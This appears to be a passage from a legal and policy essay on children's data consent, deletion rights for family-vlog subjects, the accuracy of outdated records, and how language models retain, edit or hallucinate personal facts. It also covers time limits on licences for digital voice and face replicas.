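Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a parent must give or authorise consent for online services offered directly to a child until the child reaches the age of digital consent, which is 16 by default rather than 18. The child can then confirm, modify or withdraw what the parent agreed to. According to EDPB guidelines, the parent's consent remains valid if the child does nothing, but the controller must tell her that she can withdraw it, which makes the arrangement close to a thick opt-out. The guidelines don't specify what happens to the consent if the controller never tells her. More detailed guidelines on children's data may settle that, but the board was still working on them in January 2026, according to the EDPB's *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026).

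Article 17(1)(f) gives people a separate ground for erasure of data that a controller collected in connection with an online service of the kind Article 8 describes. The ground depends on the person's age when the data was collected, so it doesn't expire as they get older. A forty-year-old could use it to have a profile she set up at twelve erased.

Recital 65, in the GDPR's preamble, covers people who consented as children and later want their data erased. A recital guides how courts and regulators read the law but creates no right by itself. The UK has kept the same wording, and its regulator, the ICO, has told organisations to comply with these erasure requests whenever they can. Freedom of expression can still override the right to erasure, but the ICO expects the right to prevail more often when the person provided the data as a child. *A Child's Right to be Forgotten* describes a case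 where the right might fail, in which a child grows up to be a politician and their online past matters to voters.

The right to have data erased belongs to the person the data is about, even if a parent gave the consent. *Case Studies Erasure*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a parent who asked a charity to erase data from years earlier about a child who had since turned 18. The regulator advised that the parent could no longer make the request, but the adult child could make it herself or give the parent a signed letter of authority.

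Under these rules, a parent's consent can remain in effect after the parent loses the power to withdraw it. After Ana turns eighteen, her parent can't end the permission on her behalf, and she won't end it herself if she doesn't know about it. The duty to inform her is the main safeguard, and it is weakest when a developer doesn't know who she is.

### Deletion rights in the United States

American law gives parents more freedom. Simone's *When Parents Decide That All the World's a Stage* discusses *Shields v. Gross*, a 1983 case about nude photographs of the actor Brooke Shields, taken with her mother's consent when she was a child. New York's highest court held that the consent was valid under state law and continued to bind Shields as an adult, leaving her no right to revoke it or object. The photographer could go on selling the pictures, except to pornographic publications.

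The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), covers only children under 13, so it doesn't help someone who turns 18. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child. It applies only to what a service collects from the child, so it doesn't cover a video that a parent posts about her. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its COPPA rule in 2025. A service may now keep a child's data only for as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purpose of collection, may not keep it indefinitely, and must have a written policy with a timetable for deletion. Because this limit depends on the purpose and not on the child's age, data from a nine-year-old may be due for deletion while she is still nine. The commission has also ordered companies to delete models built on children's data.

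Several states have created a right for people whose families filmed them for money. Shari Franke, whose mother ran a YouTube channel about their family and later went to prison for child abuse, campaigned for Utah's law. *SB 1247 (Padilla)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes her testimony to legislators: "We cannot give consent to our parents to post our lives."

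The table compares three of these laws. Its sources are the Utah Legislature's *Child Actor Regulations* (2025), the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to be forgotten* (2025) and, for California, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1247* (2026).

| | Utah | Montana | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | Videos by a creator with at least $150,000 of social media income in a year, where the child was in at least 30% of the content | Videos for which a platform paid the parents | Paid images and videos by a family member, where the child was in at least 30% of that person's content |
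| Who must remove them | The creator | The platform | The family member |
| Deadline | Ten business days after notice | None; the platform must take "all reasonable steps" | Ten business days after notice or a direct request |
| Refusal | Allowed with reasons; the person can then sue | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Money | Actual damages, usually with legal costs | Not mentioned | Actual damages, $3,000 a day and legal fees |

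California's governor approved SB 1247 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the law, a person who is at least 18 can ask a relative who posted a video showing her under the age of 18 to delete it or edit her out. Platforms must offer a clear way to make the request. If their tool doesn't send it straight to the relative, they must pass it on within three business days. The relative then has ten business days to comply. A parent who is thirty days late owes $90,000, plus any actual damages.

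The 30% threshold determines who has the right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1247 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that the bill's author accepted it so that people could not demand the removal of incidental appearances. The committee's amendment counted the child's share of the parent's paid content. The enacted definition counts the child's share of everything the parent shares on social media, so that share may fall below 30% if the parent also posts hundreds of unpaid pictures of food. The enacted definition also doesn't specify a period for measuring the share. Utah's law avoids this vagueness by counting minutes of video each month and averaging them over a year.

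An older California law does almost the opposite, requiring websites and apps to let registered users who are minors remove what they posted themselves. As the two laws are worded, a 17-year-old can demand the removal of videos she posted but not those her mother posted, and this reverses when she turns 18. In practice, most platforms let anyone delete their own posts. Minnesota's law, in the text that Simone quotes, doesn't make people wait until 18, and gives the right to anyone aged 13 or over and to adults who appeared as children.

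SB 1247 doesn't apply to parents who post for free, however often they post or however embarrassing the posts are. It also doesn't apply to strangers, including an AI developer that trained on a video, because it requires only the relative to delete content, and covers only content on social media platforms. A platform that trained its own model on the video has no duty under this law beyond handling the deletion request. Simone accepts that a right to deletion can't recover a video that somebody has already downloaded or reposted. Deletion can still keep the video out of later models if it happens before their developers download it.

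### Objections to the deletion laws

A parent's video is also the parent's speech, and often an account of the parent's own life. The Senate committee acknowledged that SB 1247 could raise constitutional concerns about speech and parental rights, and found no case law on how those rights fit with a child's privacy. As of April 2026, apparently no one had challenged the laws in Minnesota and Utah in court. Simone responds that a right that begins at 18 leaves parents free to raise their children as they see fit, and affects only families that made money from the videos.

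This answer is good on parental rights but weaker on speech, since an order to delete a video restricts the speaker whatever the age of the person in it. On speech, Simone relies on a case about a photographer who constantly followed Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The court found that pictures of her daily life were of "minuscule importance to the public", and Simone argues that a toddler's tantrum matters even less. But the photographer had harassed Onassis, and a parent who films at home usually hasn't harassed anyone. Utah's law looks easier to defend because its courts must weigh the creator's interests and the public interest. California's courts must also consider a set of factors before ordering a removal, but these all concern harm to the person in the video.

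Family videos also tend to show more than one child. A sister may be proud of a video that her brother wants deleted, and she may lose money if it is, because California and Utah both require some parents to set aside part of their earnings for the children they film. Neither law gives her a say in the deletion, but both let the parent edit the video instead, which protects her if her brother is easy to cut out. In Utah, the edit must remove his face, his name and any story told about him. California requires only that he no longer be "featured", a word the law doesn't define. A video about two children fighting over a birthday cake would be hard to edit enough to satisfy either law.

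The burden on platforms is modest in California, because they only have to build a request tool and forward messages. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, in a letter reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1247* (2026), stressed that platforms face no liability for the content. They also don't have to judge who is right. *A Child's Right to be Forgotten* warns that under the GDPR, companies that must judge erasure requests need trained staff, and may delete whatever is in doubt to avoid a dispute. Platforms have a larger burden in Montana, where they have to do the deleting themselves.

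The Civil Justice Association of California, the bill's only registered opponent, argued that such claims are easy to bring and that fixed daily penalties encourage abuse. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that most parents will take a video down when their child asks, and that the law is for people whose parents refuse. The daily penalty seems high for a small channel, since a parent who earned $2,000 from a video could owe more than that after one day's delay. Awarding only actual damages, as Utah does, would be fairer to such parents, but people with little money would find the law harder to use because they would have to prove their losses.

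### Ana's photograph and her voice

Under the EDPB's approach, the parent's consent to the photograph continued until Ana withdrew it in March 2026, which she could do without her parent's agreement. That consent could therefore cover the January training, but only if the parent had validly agreed to AI training.

She probably can't use Article 17(1)(f) for the photograph, because a sitting with a photographer isn't an online service. She can instead ask for erasure on the ground that she has withdrawn consent, and cite Recital 65, which the ICO applies to offline consent too. If she had uploaded the same picture to a social network at nine, she would have both grounds. If nobody told her she could withdraw consent, she can fairly complain about that as well.

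The voice licence is a contract, so whether she can cancel it as an adult depends mainly on national contract law, though some laws set separate limits on replica licences signed for minors. Withdrawing her consent to data processing doesn't by itself cancel the licence. The developer could still have a contract that allows it to use her voice but no longer have her consent to process the recordings. It would then need another legal basis under data protection law to use them.

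If Ana had grown up in California, SB 1247 would give her no claim against the photographer, who isn't a relative. If her mother had posted the picture on a paid family channel that met the 30% test, Ana could have it removed starting in 2027. The law would not require the developer to delete its copy.

### Why abusive images stay illegal

A sexual abuse image of a child remains illegal after she becomes an adult, even if she then consents to it, because the law depends on her age when she was depicted. Making the image was a crime, whereas most family videos were lawful to make, so the law can reasonably leave it to the grown child to say whether she objects to them. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court reasoned that sexual abuse material is a permanent record of what happened to the child and that its circulation adds to the harm.

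If the legality of a child abuse image depended on the victim's present age, every such image would become legal in time, and people who traded in them would have a reason to store them until the victims grew up. Police would also have to identify each victim and establish her current age, often with nothing but the picture. Federal law lets people who were victimized as minors sue over injuries they suffer as adults, for example when the images resurface. A developer that finds an abuse image in its training data can't make it lawful by waiting until the victim is an adult or by getting her permission.

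## When does a true record become a wrong one?

Nothing written about Ana's photograph became false when she turned eighteen. But suppose her change of name in 2025 was from Ana Horvat to Ana Weber. The developer's caption, its transcripts and the voice licence all use the old name. Some of these records are now wrong, while others are still correct.

### Correct it, date it, restrict it or delete it

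A complaint about a record can concern four different situations:

| The record | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Was always false | A caption spells her old surname "Horvath" | Correct it |
| Was true and is now out of date | A contact list gives Ana Horvat as her current name | Update it, or add a date |
| Is true of the past and correctly dated | The licence names the speaker as Ana Horvat in July 2022 | Keep it |
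| Is true but should no longer count against the person | A minor conviction from long ago | Restrict its use, and sometimes delete it |

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and whether data is accurate depends on why they process it. Under Article 16, Ana can have inaccurate data corrected and add her own statement to an incomplete record. If she disputes an entry's accuracy, Article 18 lets her limit the controller mostly to storing the entry while the controller checks it.

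Controllers only have to keep personal data up to date "where necessary". According to the ICO, an employer must update its payroll when someone gets a pay rise, but a shop that keeps the record of a single order needn't check whether the customer still lives at the same address. A company with a marketing list doesn't have to trace people who move, though it must change the entry if a letter comes back marked "not at this address". A developer could treat names the same way. It wouldn't have to search for everyone in its captions who has married or divorced, but it would update Ana's name once she writes to it as Ana Weber.

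Adding a date is often the easiest correction. In the ICO's example, when someone moves from London to Manchester, a record that they currently live in London becomes wrong, but a record that they once lived there is still right. A record of a mistake can also be accurate. A hospital may keep a misdiagnosis on file because it explains the patient's treatment, as long as the file makes clear that the diagnosis was wrong.

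Two statements of UK law seem to conflict on whether later facts can make a true record inaccurate. ICO's *Use accurate personal information* advises that they can't, so a news archive stays accurate if readers can see that it is an archive. The law blog Information Rights and Wrongs quotes a judgment under which data that was accurate when first published can be inaccurate because it has "become misleading or out of date". Under that judgment, a data protection claim depends on the facts when the court is asked for a remedy, rather than the facts at publication, as in defamation.

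The two are consistent if accuracy depends on what a reader would take the record to mean today. A news story dated 2015 that calls her Ana Horvat is still accurate because readers would take it to describe 2015, but an undated profile with the same sentence is wrong because they would take it to describe the present.

The developer needs to keep both of Ana's names, with the date of the change. She withdraws her consent in March 2026 as Ana Weber, but the licence and the recordings are filed under Ana Horvat. A developer that never recorded the new name may fail to find her, and one that replaced the old name in every file could no longer match its records to the signed contract. The developer should, however, remove the name from the photograph's caption altogether, because training an image model doesn't require the identity of the girl in the picture.

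### What is an entry in a register for?

Purpose was central to *Deldits*, a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises the facts. VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity, supported by medical certificates stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority still entered VP in its register as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

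The Court left the Hungarian judges to establish why the authority had collected the data. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lives, not the one assigned at birth. Hungary could not refuse a correction on the ground that its law has no procedure for recognising a change of gender. It may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, such as a medical certificate, but may never require proof of surgery.

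*Deldits* belongs in the first row of the table. FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, classifies the entry as data that was "incorrect from the time of inclusion". The authority already had the certificates when it made the entry. Someone who transitions ten years after registering has an entry of the second kind, which was once right but is now out of date. The purpose test should lead to the same correction, since data that officials use to identify people has to be current. But an entry that was wrong from the start may have misled every official who relied on it, whereas an outdated one was correct until the change.

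Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since read *Deldits* narrowly. Szabó, who advised the claimant's lawyer, describes the decision in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (2026). A trans woman asked for a correction to the "sex" entry in the national register of personal data and addresses. The Kúria refused because that register takes the entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth. On this reasoning, the entry was still accurate because it had never described how she lives now.

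The Kúria is right that a record of sex at birth doesn't become false when someone transitions. But officials use this register to identify people in the present, and its field is called "sex", not "sex at birth". If a controller could defend an old entry by saying it only ever described the past, the duty to keep data up to date would mean very little. Szabó suggests keeping sex at birth in the birth registry and current gender in the identification database.

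A person may also have a right to an official change for reasons other than accuracy. In *Shipova*, decided on 12 March 2026, the Court held that a member state must allow its nationals who have exercised free movement to amend their gender data. The CJEU's *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment* (2026) describes the case of a Bulgarian woman living in Italy. The data includes first and family names, according to EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026), a note from an association of private international lawyers. Ana's task is easier because her name has already changed, so she only has to show the developer a document that proves it.

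### A true entry that someone wants gone

Nobody disputes that a priest in Ghent baptised a man known in court papers as JM. The baptism took place on 26 June 1955, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*. In March 2021, JM asked the Catholic diocese to delete him from all its records. According to The Pillar, a Catholic news site, the diocese drew two diagonal lines across his baptism entry and added a note that he had "left the Church". His name remained legible. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese to erase the data. The diocese appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal referred the case, *Bisdom Gent*, to the EU's top court.

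The Church's argument would put the register in the third row of the table. COMECE (2026), which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, maintains that a baptismal register records that a baptism took place, not anyone's faith or membership, and that this remains true whatever the person later believes. Ireland's regulator accepted much of this. BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection* quotes the regulator's suggestion that the archbishop could add a statement that the person no longer wishes to be identified as a Roman Catholic.

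That is a good answer to a claim for rectification, but JM can object to the processing of a fact without denying it. Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court, reasoned this way in her opinion of 1 October 2026 (CJEU, *Abogada General Medina*, 2026). The diocese could lawfully hold the data on the basis of legitimate interests until JM asked to leave. Once he objected, it needed compelling grounds to continue. Proper administration of the sacraments can be such a ground, because the Church allows each person only one baptism and needs to know who has had it. The national court must then decide whether keeping the data is necessary for that purpose, and whether the Church's interest outweighs JM's. It should consider his reasons and how a refusal would affect him.

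If the diocese loses that argument, it could still claim to be keeping an archive in the public interest. Medina sets strict conditions for this, requiring the archive to serve society as a whole, rest on a legal duty to keep records and be open in some way to the authorities or the public. If that claim fails too, the diocese must make the details unreadable so that nobody can easily identify JM. Crossing out the name but leaving it legible isn't enough. The diocese can still keep a record that a baptism took place on that day in that church.

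This would preserve much of the history but remove the detail the Church needs to prevent a second baptism. COMECE also reasonably argues that the entry concerns other people. It names the parents, godparents and minister, and The Pillar reports the bishops' example of a former Catholic's ex-spouse who needs the entry as evidence for a Church annulment. A court could partly meet that concern by covering only JM's details, though a parent's name may be enough to identify him.

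Medina's opinion doesn't bind the judges. InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (5 December 2026) reported that they would rule in 2027. If they follow her, a controller won't be able to refuse erasure just by showing that its records are true and properly dated.

### Facts that expire

Other laws limit the use of true information even if no one objects. The UK's *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* (1974) does this for criminal convictions. According to Nacro's *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* (2024), most convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. The Act then treats the person as if the conviction had never happened, and the person doesn't have to disclose it to most employers.

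In practice, this changes only what happens afterwards. An employer who lawfully turned him down the year before still did nothing wrong, and the record still exists. The *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* says that an Exceptions Order lists cases in which people may still have to declare spent convictions. Some childhood offences can currently be disclosed for life. On 12 November 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on ending lifelong disclosure for some of them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New proposals to stop childhood crimes closing doors for life* (2026).

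Deletion suits cases in which the state no longer considers the act itself a crime. England and Wales will automatically pardon women convicted of ending their own pregnancies and delete the qualifying police and court records, as IBTimes UK's *UK Automatically Pardons Women Prosecuted for Abortions, Erases Criminal Records* (2026) reports. Theft is still a crime, so the law hides the record of an old theft from most people but lets a few see it. The case for deletion is stronger when an accusation was never proved. In a Bulgarian case about a police officer, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that an employer must erase a dropped criminal investigation from a personnel file, according to MLex's *Storing staff data from an investigative probe is personal data* (2025).

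In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit bureaus from reporting most negative information after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. For a debt that has gone to a collector, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower first fell behind, and selling the debt doesn't restart them. The limits don't cover criminal convictions, or reports for large loans or well-paid jobs. They also restrict only what the bureau reports, so a bank can keep its own records of bad customers indefinitely.

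Search engines posed a harder problem because they make old records easy to find without creating them. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover debts. The notices were accurate, and the newspaper was entitled to keep them online. The CJEU still held that people can ask a search engine to drop links from the results for their name when the information is no longer relevant. It made an exception for cases where the public has an overriding interest in finding the information, for example because of the person's role in public life. Searches for other words can still lead to the page.

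People have combined the two sets of rules. Unlock, a UK charity for people with convictions, advises anyone asking Google to delist an article to point out that the conviction is spent. This gives them a definite date from which to argue that the article is no longer relevant.

Fairness and incentives are better reasons for letting old facts fade than their declining predictive value. A debt from eight years ago may still help a lender predict repayment, and if it didn't, lenders would have no reason to use it and no law would be needed. But a lender gains very little from one more old fact, while the borrower may lose a home over it. People also have less reason to repay their debts or stay out of trouble if doing so never improves their prospects.

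But when the law hides a carer's conviction for theft, someone who hires that carer for an elderly parent takes a risk without knowing it. Employers who can't see records may fall back on guesses based on the groups applicants belong to, which hurts applicants who have no record. Voters should be able to learn what a candidate did twenty years ago, even if a landlord shouldn't ask a tenant about something that old.

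Restricting how a record is used answers these objections better than deleting it, because a school may need to know about a conviction that a landlord does not. A fixed period is easy to apply but arbitrary for cases near the cutoff. Weighing each case individually, as in delisting, is fairer to unusual cases, but it lets a private company make the first decision about what the public can easily find.

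### Old facts in a language model

Restricted use depends on showing a fact to some people and not to others, but a language model has the same weights for everyone who uses it. A model that learned about a spent conviction from an old local newspaper may repeat it to a prospective employer as readily as to a historian, and may leave out the date.

Dates also go missing because of how models learn. Training stops on a certain day, and most of the text is older than that. A web page from 2019 that begins "Ana Horvat lives in" uses the present tense, and the model learns to continue such sentences in the same tense. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a subject can stop well before its official cutoff, partly because new crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages. A model trained in January 2026 would probably give Ana's old name, because it appears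 in nineteen years of text and her new one in only a few months of it.

A model can also produce a claim that was never true. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 that this breached the accuracy principle, and that a small notice about possible mistakes did not excuse it. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer, but noyb objected that the false claim might still be in the model.

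The notice is somewhat relevant, since accuracy depends on purpose and nobody expects a true biography from a tool that writes fiction. But people ask a chatbot who someone is because they want to know, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for such questions. Readers can't tell from a general warning which parts of the answer about Holmen are invented.

Holmen's case and Ana's need different fixes. Ana's old name comes from text that the developer can find and correct before it trains again. As far as anyone knows, no page accused Holmen of murder, so there was nothing to correct in the training data. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer has to examine the model itself, because models fail to retain some of their training data and generate claims that were never in it.

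However, CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that developers generally can't yet find one person's data in a model, and Graßhoff and colleagues warn that companies could use this as a loophole. They say most people regard retraining on corrected data as the remedy most in line with the GDPR, but it is very expensive. Unlearning methods, which a later section explains, can help if the developer removes the old fact and then trains the model on the new one. An output filter leaves the error in the weights, and users sometimes get round it. Filters can also hide too much. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth for a public figure, OpenAI answered that it could block information about him but not correct the date alone.

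### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing is an attempt to change a single fact in a model's weights without retraining, which OpenAI said it couldn't do. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It relies on the finding that certain middle layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes a person's name, one of these layers takes a list of numbers, k, that represents the person and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. The result, Wk, carries facts about that person to later layers.

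To change Ana's surname, the editor first searches for a different result, v, that makes the model answer "Weber". It then replaces W with a new matrix W′ such that W′k = v, while disturbing the results for other inputs as little as possible. The solution adds one correction to the old matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives and steers the correction away from directions that many other inputs use. The whole operation takes seconds or minutes on a small model.

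A model stores a fact about a person in more than one place. After an edit to update Ana's surname, the model may answer "What is Ana's surname?" correctly and still give her old name when someone asks who recorded a certain audiobook. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, against 96.8% in earlier tests, which had fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding. The methods failed badly when the team made a thousand edits in a row, which is a serious limit for a company that receives correction requests every day.

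Even a perfect edit of this kind can be the wrong remedy. It replaces "Horvat" with "Weber" as though the old name had always been false, but Ana was Ana Horvat when she recorded her voice in 2022. A model that has lost this fact will give a wrong answer about the licence. If there is another Ana Horvat who has not changed her name, the edit may rename her too.

### Looking it up instead

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping changeable facts outside the weights. The system looks up the person in a database or on the web and gives the model what it finds, and the model answers from that. Correcting Ana's name then means changing one entry. The entry can hold both names with their dates, which the weights can't do reliably. In Cohen's tests, giving the model the new fact in its prompt worked better than the methods that edited the weights.

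Lookup also makes restricted use possible again, because the system can check who is asking before it retrieves anything. That matters if Ana changed her name to get away from a violent relative. The link between her two names is true and correctly dated, and the developer needs it to find her licence, but it should not appear in an answer to a stranger.

However, the old name remains in the weights, and the model may fall back on it when the search finds nothing or when the model ignores the results. The search results can also be out of date. An undated profile from 2019 may state the same old fact in the present tense, so the system has to give the model the date of each page and prefer recent pages for questions about the present. A private person such as Ana may have no reliable public page, and a system that finds none should decline to say who she is.

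## How long does permission to copy a face or voice last?

A developer can update Ana's name by changing one database entry, but her voice is harder to deal with because a model built from recordings she made at sixteen can produce speech she never recorded, and will still be able to when she is fifty. The licence her parent signed in 2022 should set how long this may continue, but it probably doesn't if it was written for ordinary recordings.

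### One consent, many performances

A recording preserves one performance, so its owner can sell it for decades without the speaker's words or age changing. A digital replica gives new performances. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026), California law defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated voice or likeness of an identifiable person. The person either didn't perform in the work, or did perform but someone materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. Someone who agrees to a recording knows roughly what people will hear her say, but someone who agrees to a replica may do so before the script exists.

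James Earl Jones first voiced Darth Vader in 1977. By 2022, when he was 91, he had allowed the film company Lucasfilm to recreate his younger voice from archive recordings. He died in 2024. The next year, with his family's approval, the video game *Fortnite* added a Vader who answered players' questions in the recreated voice.

This also affects when legal protection should start. Under Danish copyright law, protection for a recorded performance runs from the date of the performance or its release. Under that rule, a replica that speaks every day would start a new period of protection every day. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* explains that Denmark's proposed protection against imitations runs from the person's death instead, partly because that is easier to calculate.

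### Time limits in laws and contracts

California and Tennessee have laws on digital replicas, and US federal and Danish lawmakers have proposed others. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, has negotiated its own terms.

| Rule | Longest licence during life | After death |
|---|---|---|
| California (AB 2602 and AB 1836) | No fixed limit | 70 years |
| Tennessee (ELVIS Act) | No fixed limit | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use |
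| US NO FAKES Act (proposed) | 10 years; for a minor 5 years, ending at 18 | 10 years, renewable in 5-year steps up to 70 |
| Denmark (draft law) | No fixed limit | 50 years |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television contract of 2023 | Depends on the uses the performer agreed to | Consent continues unless the performer limited it |

California's AB 2602 regulates how a contract describes the uses of a replica, not how long permission lasts. Jasnow's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* summarises it as requiring both a "reasonably specific description" of the proposed use and a lawyer or union to represent the actor. The statute is weaker than that, because it voids a clause only if the description is too vague and the performer also lacked proper representation. Even a vague clause remains valid if the use fits the rest of the contract and the character of the original performance.

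A good description of the permitted use can limit time indirectly, since a licence for one named audiobook has little value once the audiobook is finished. But "audiobook narration" is fairly specific too, and a company could rely on it for forty years. A written end date is a more reliable way to make a permission end.

AB 2602 helps people who signed long ago, because it applies to new performances made from 1 January 2025, whatever the date of the contract. Many old film contracts grant rights in all media "now known or hereafter devised", and a studio might read that as permission for a replica. A lawyer who negotiated such a contract in 1990 doesn't count as proper representation, because the lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights specifically.

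The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years, in a written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the uses. A licence would be valid "only to the extent" that it stays within the limit, so a 25-year licence would presumably lapse after ten years instead of being void from the start. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reported on the bill's progress in June, and the Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June.

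A ten-year cap limits the harm from failing to foresee a use, and it gives a performer who signed while unknown a chance to renegotiate. But a buyer planning a long series may pay less for a licence that has to end, or choose an established performer instead.

After a licence expires, the bill would let a replica that is already part of a finished recording or film stay in use on the old licence's terms. That is reasonable for a film, which nobody should have to destroy because one actor's licence ran out. But the clause doesn't require the company to have released the work before the licence ended, so a company could generate thousands of hours of narration in the last week of a licence and publish it over the following decade. Performers could prevent this with a contract that limits the quantity or sets a last release date.

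The caps would apply only to licences signed after the bill becomes law, so longer licences already in force would continue. They wouldn't apply where a union agreement addresses digital replicas. The bill would also leave in place state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, the day after the two California laws took effect.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. It kept the older law's time limits, so heirs can eventually lose the exclusive right to a dead person's likeness if they stop using it commercially.

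SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the film and television studios required clear consent and a reasonably specific description of the use. A producer that scanned an actor for one film needed further consent to put the replica in another. The union's 2025 video game agreement gave performers the unusual right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, when a studio could otherwise keep using their voices.

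### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would forbid making a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. It would protect everyone, not only performers. It would not forbid creating the imitation, so a developer could train a model of someone's voice and test it privately without breaking this rule.

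Whether the draft's ban applies also depends on whether people could mistake the imitation for reality. According to the draft's explanatory notes, a replica clearly labelled as artificial would not immediately fall under the ban. This leaves a large gap in protection for people who object to the copy itself. Ana might object to hearing her voice used to sell insurance, for example, even if the advertisement was labelled and listeners knew she hadn't recorded it.

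The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the rules to take effect in July 2026, but the Danish government introduced its bill only on 8 October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect around the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video of her appearing to speak. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire and political criticism would stay legal unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation.

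In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) consider the Danish approach well-intentioned but fundamentally flawed. They question whether copyright is the right branch of law for protecting a person's likeness. The choice matters for time limits because copyright gives people a period to earn money from works they created, after which everyone may use those works. People don't create their faces to sell them, and the public doesn't obviously gain anything when a private person's face becomes free to copy.

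### What Sora let people switch off

OpenAI's video app Sora let ordinary users license their own faces. According to iAfrica, people scanned their faces, generated realistic videos of themselves and could let others make videos of them too. OpenAI first called these likenesses "cameos", then renamed them "characters" after it lost a legal dispute with the company Cameo.

When OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025, it promised two controls. A person could revoke access to her likeness, which stopped others from making new videos of her, and she could remove any video that included it, even one someone else had made. The second control went further than most consent law because it applied to videos that were permitted when they were made. Neither control could remove a copy that someone had downloaded and posted on another site.

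A California bill, SB 1142, would have required both controls on large platforms that let users create replicas of other people. The state Senate Judiciary Committee worried that this could restrict constitutionally protected speech, and by April 2026 the bill's author had agreed to remove many of the revocation provisions. The concern is strongest for deletion, because a politician who lets the public make videos with his likeness shouldn't be able to delete only the unflattering ones. Revoking access is easier to defend because it leaves existing speech alone, and critics can still describe or draw him.

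OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and access for outside software was to end on 24 September. The company said it would permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

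Sora's closure stopped new videos on the platform more completely than revoking permission could, but it also ended the controls. Users could export what they had created, which presumably included videos of their friends. A person who finds an old clip of herself on another site now has to deal with that site. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Field (2026) reported that civil society groups criticized the closure for offering no redress for "reverberating" harms.

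ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, lets people who share a copy of their voice in its library set a notice period. If they later withdraw the voice, customers who already use it keep access until the period ends. This is fairer to a customer halfway through making an audiobook, but a voice owner with an urgent reason to stop has to wait. A better version would let owners end some uses at once, such as political or sexual ones, and give notice for the rest.

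### An adult voice model built from recordings at sixteen

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a replica licence for a minor would need a court's approval and would end after at most five years, or when the minor turned eighteen if that came first. Ana's licence dates from July 2022, so the five-year limit would fall in July 2027, but the licence would end on her eighteenth birthday, 1 June 2024. That was nineteen months before the developer trained its model in January 2026.

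The bill couldn't help Ana, because she signed too early and lives in the EU, but it treats recordings and replicas separately. Under the bill, the end of the replica licence wouldn't affect the rest of her contract, so a developer could keep selling the original audio if the contract allowed it. The developer could also keep selling an audiobook that a replica of her voice had narrated in 2023, but couldn't use the model to narrate another, because the exception covers only finished recordings.

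The date of the recordings doesn't have to rule out their use permanently. At nineteen, Ana could give her own permission by signing a licence that lets the developer build a model from the same files. She should give it as an adult because, if the model is used to read an advertisement in 2026, listeners will think that the adult Ana chose to read it.

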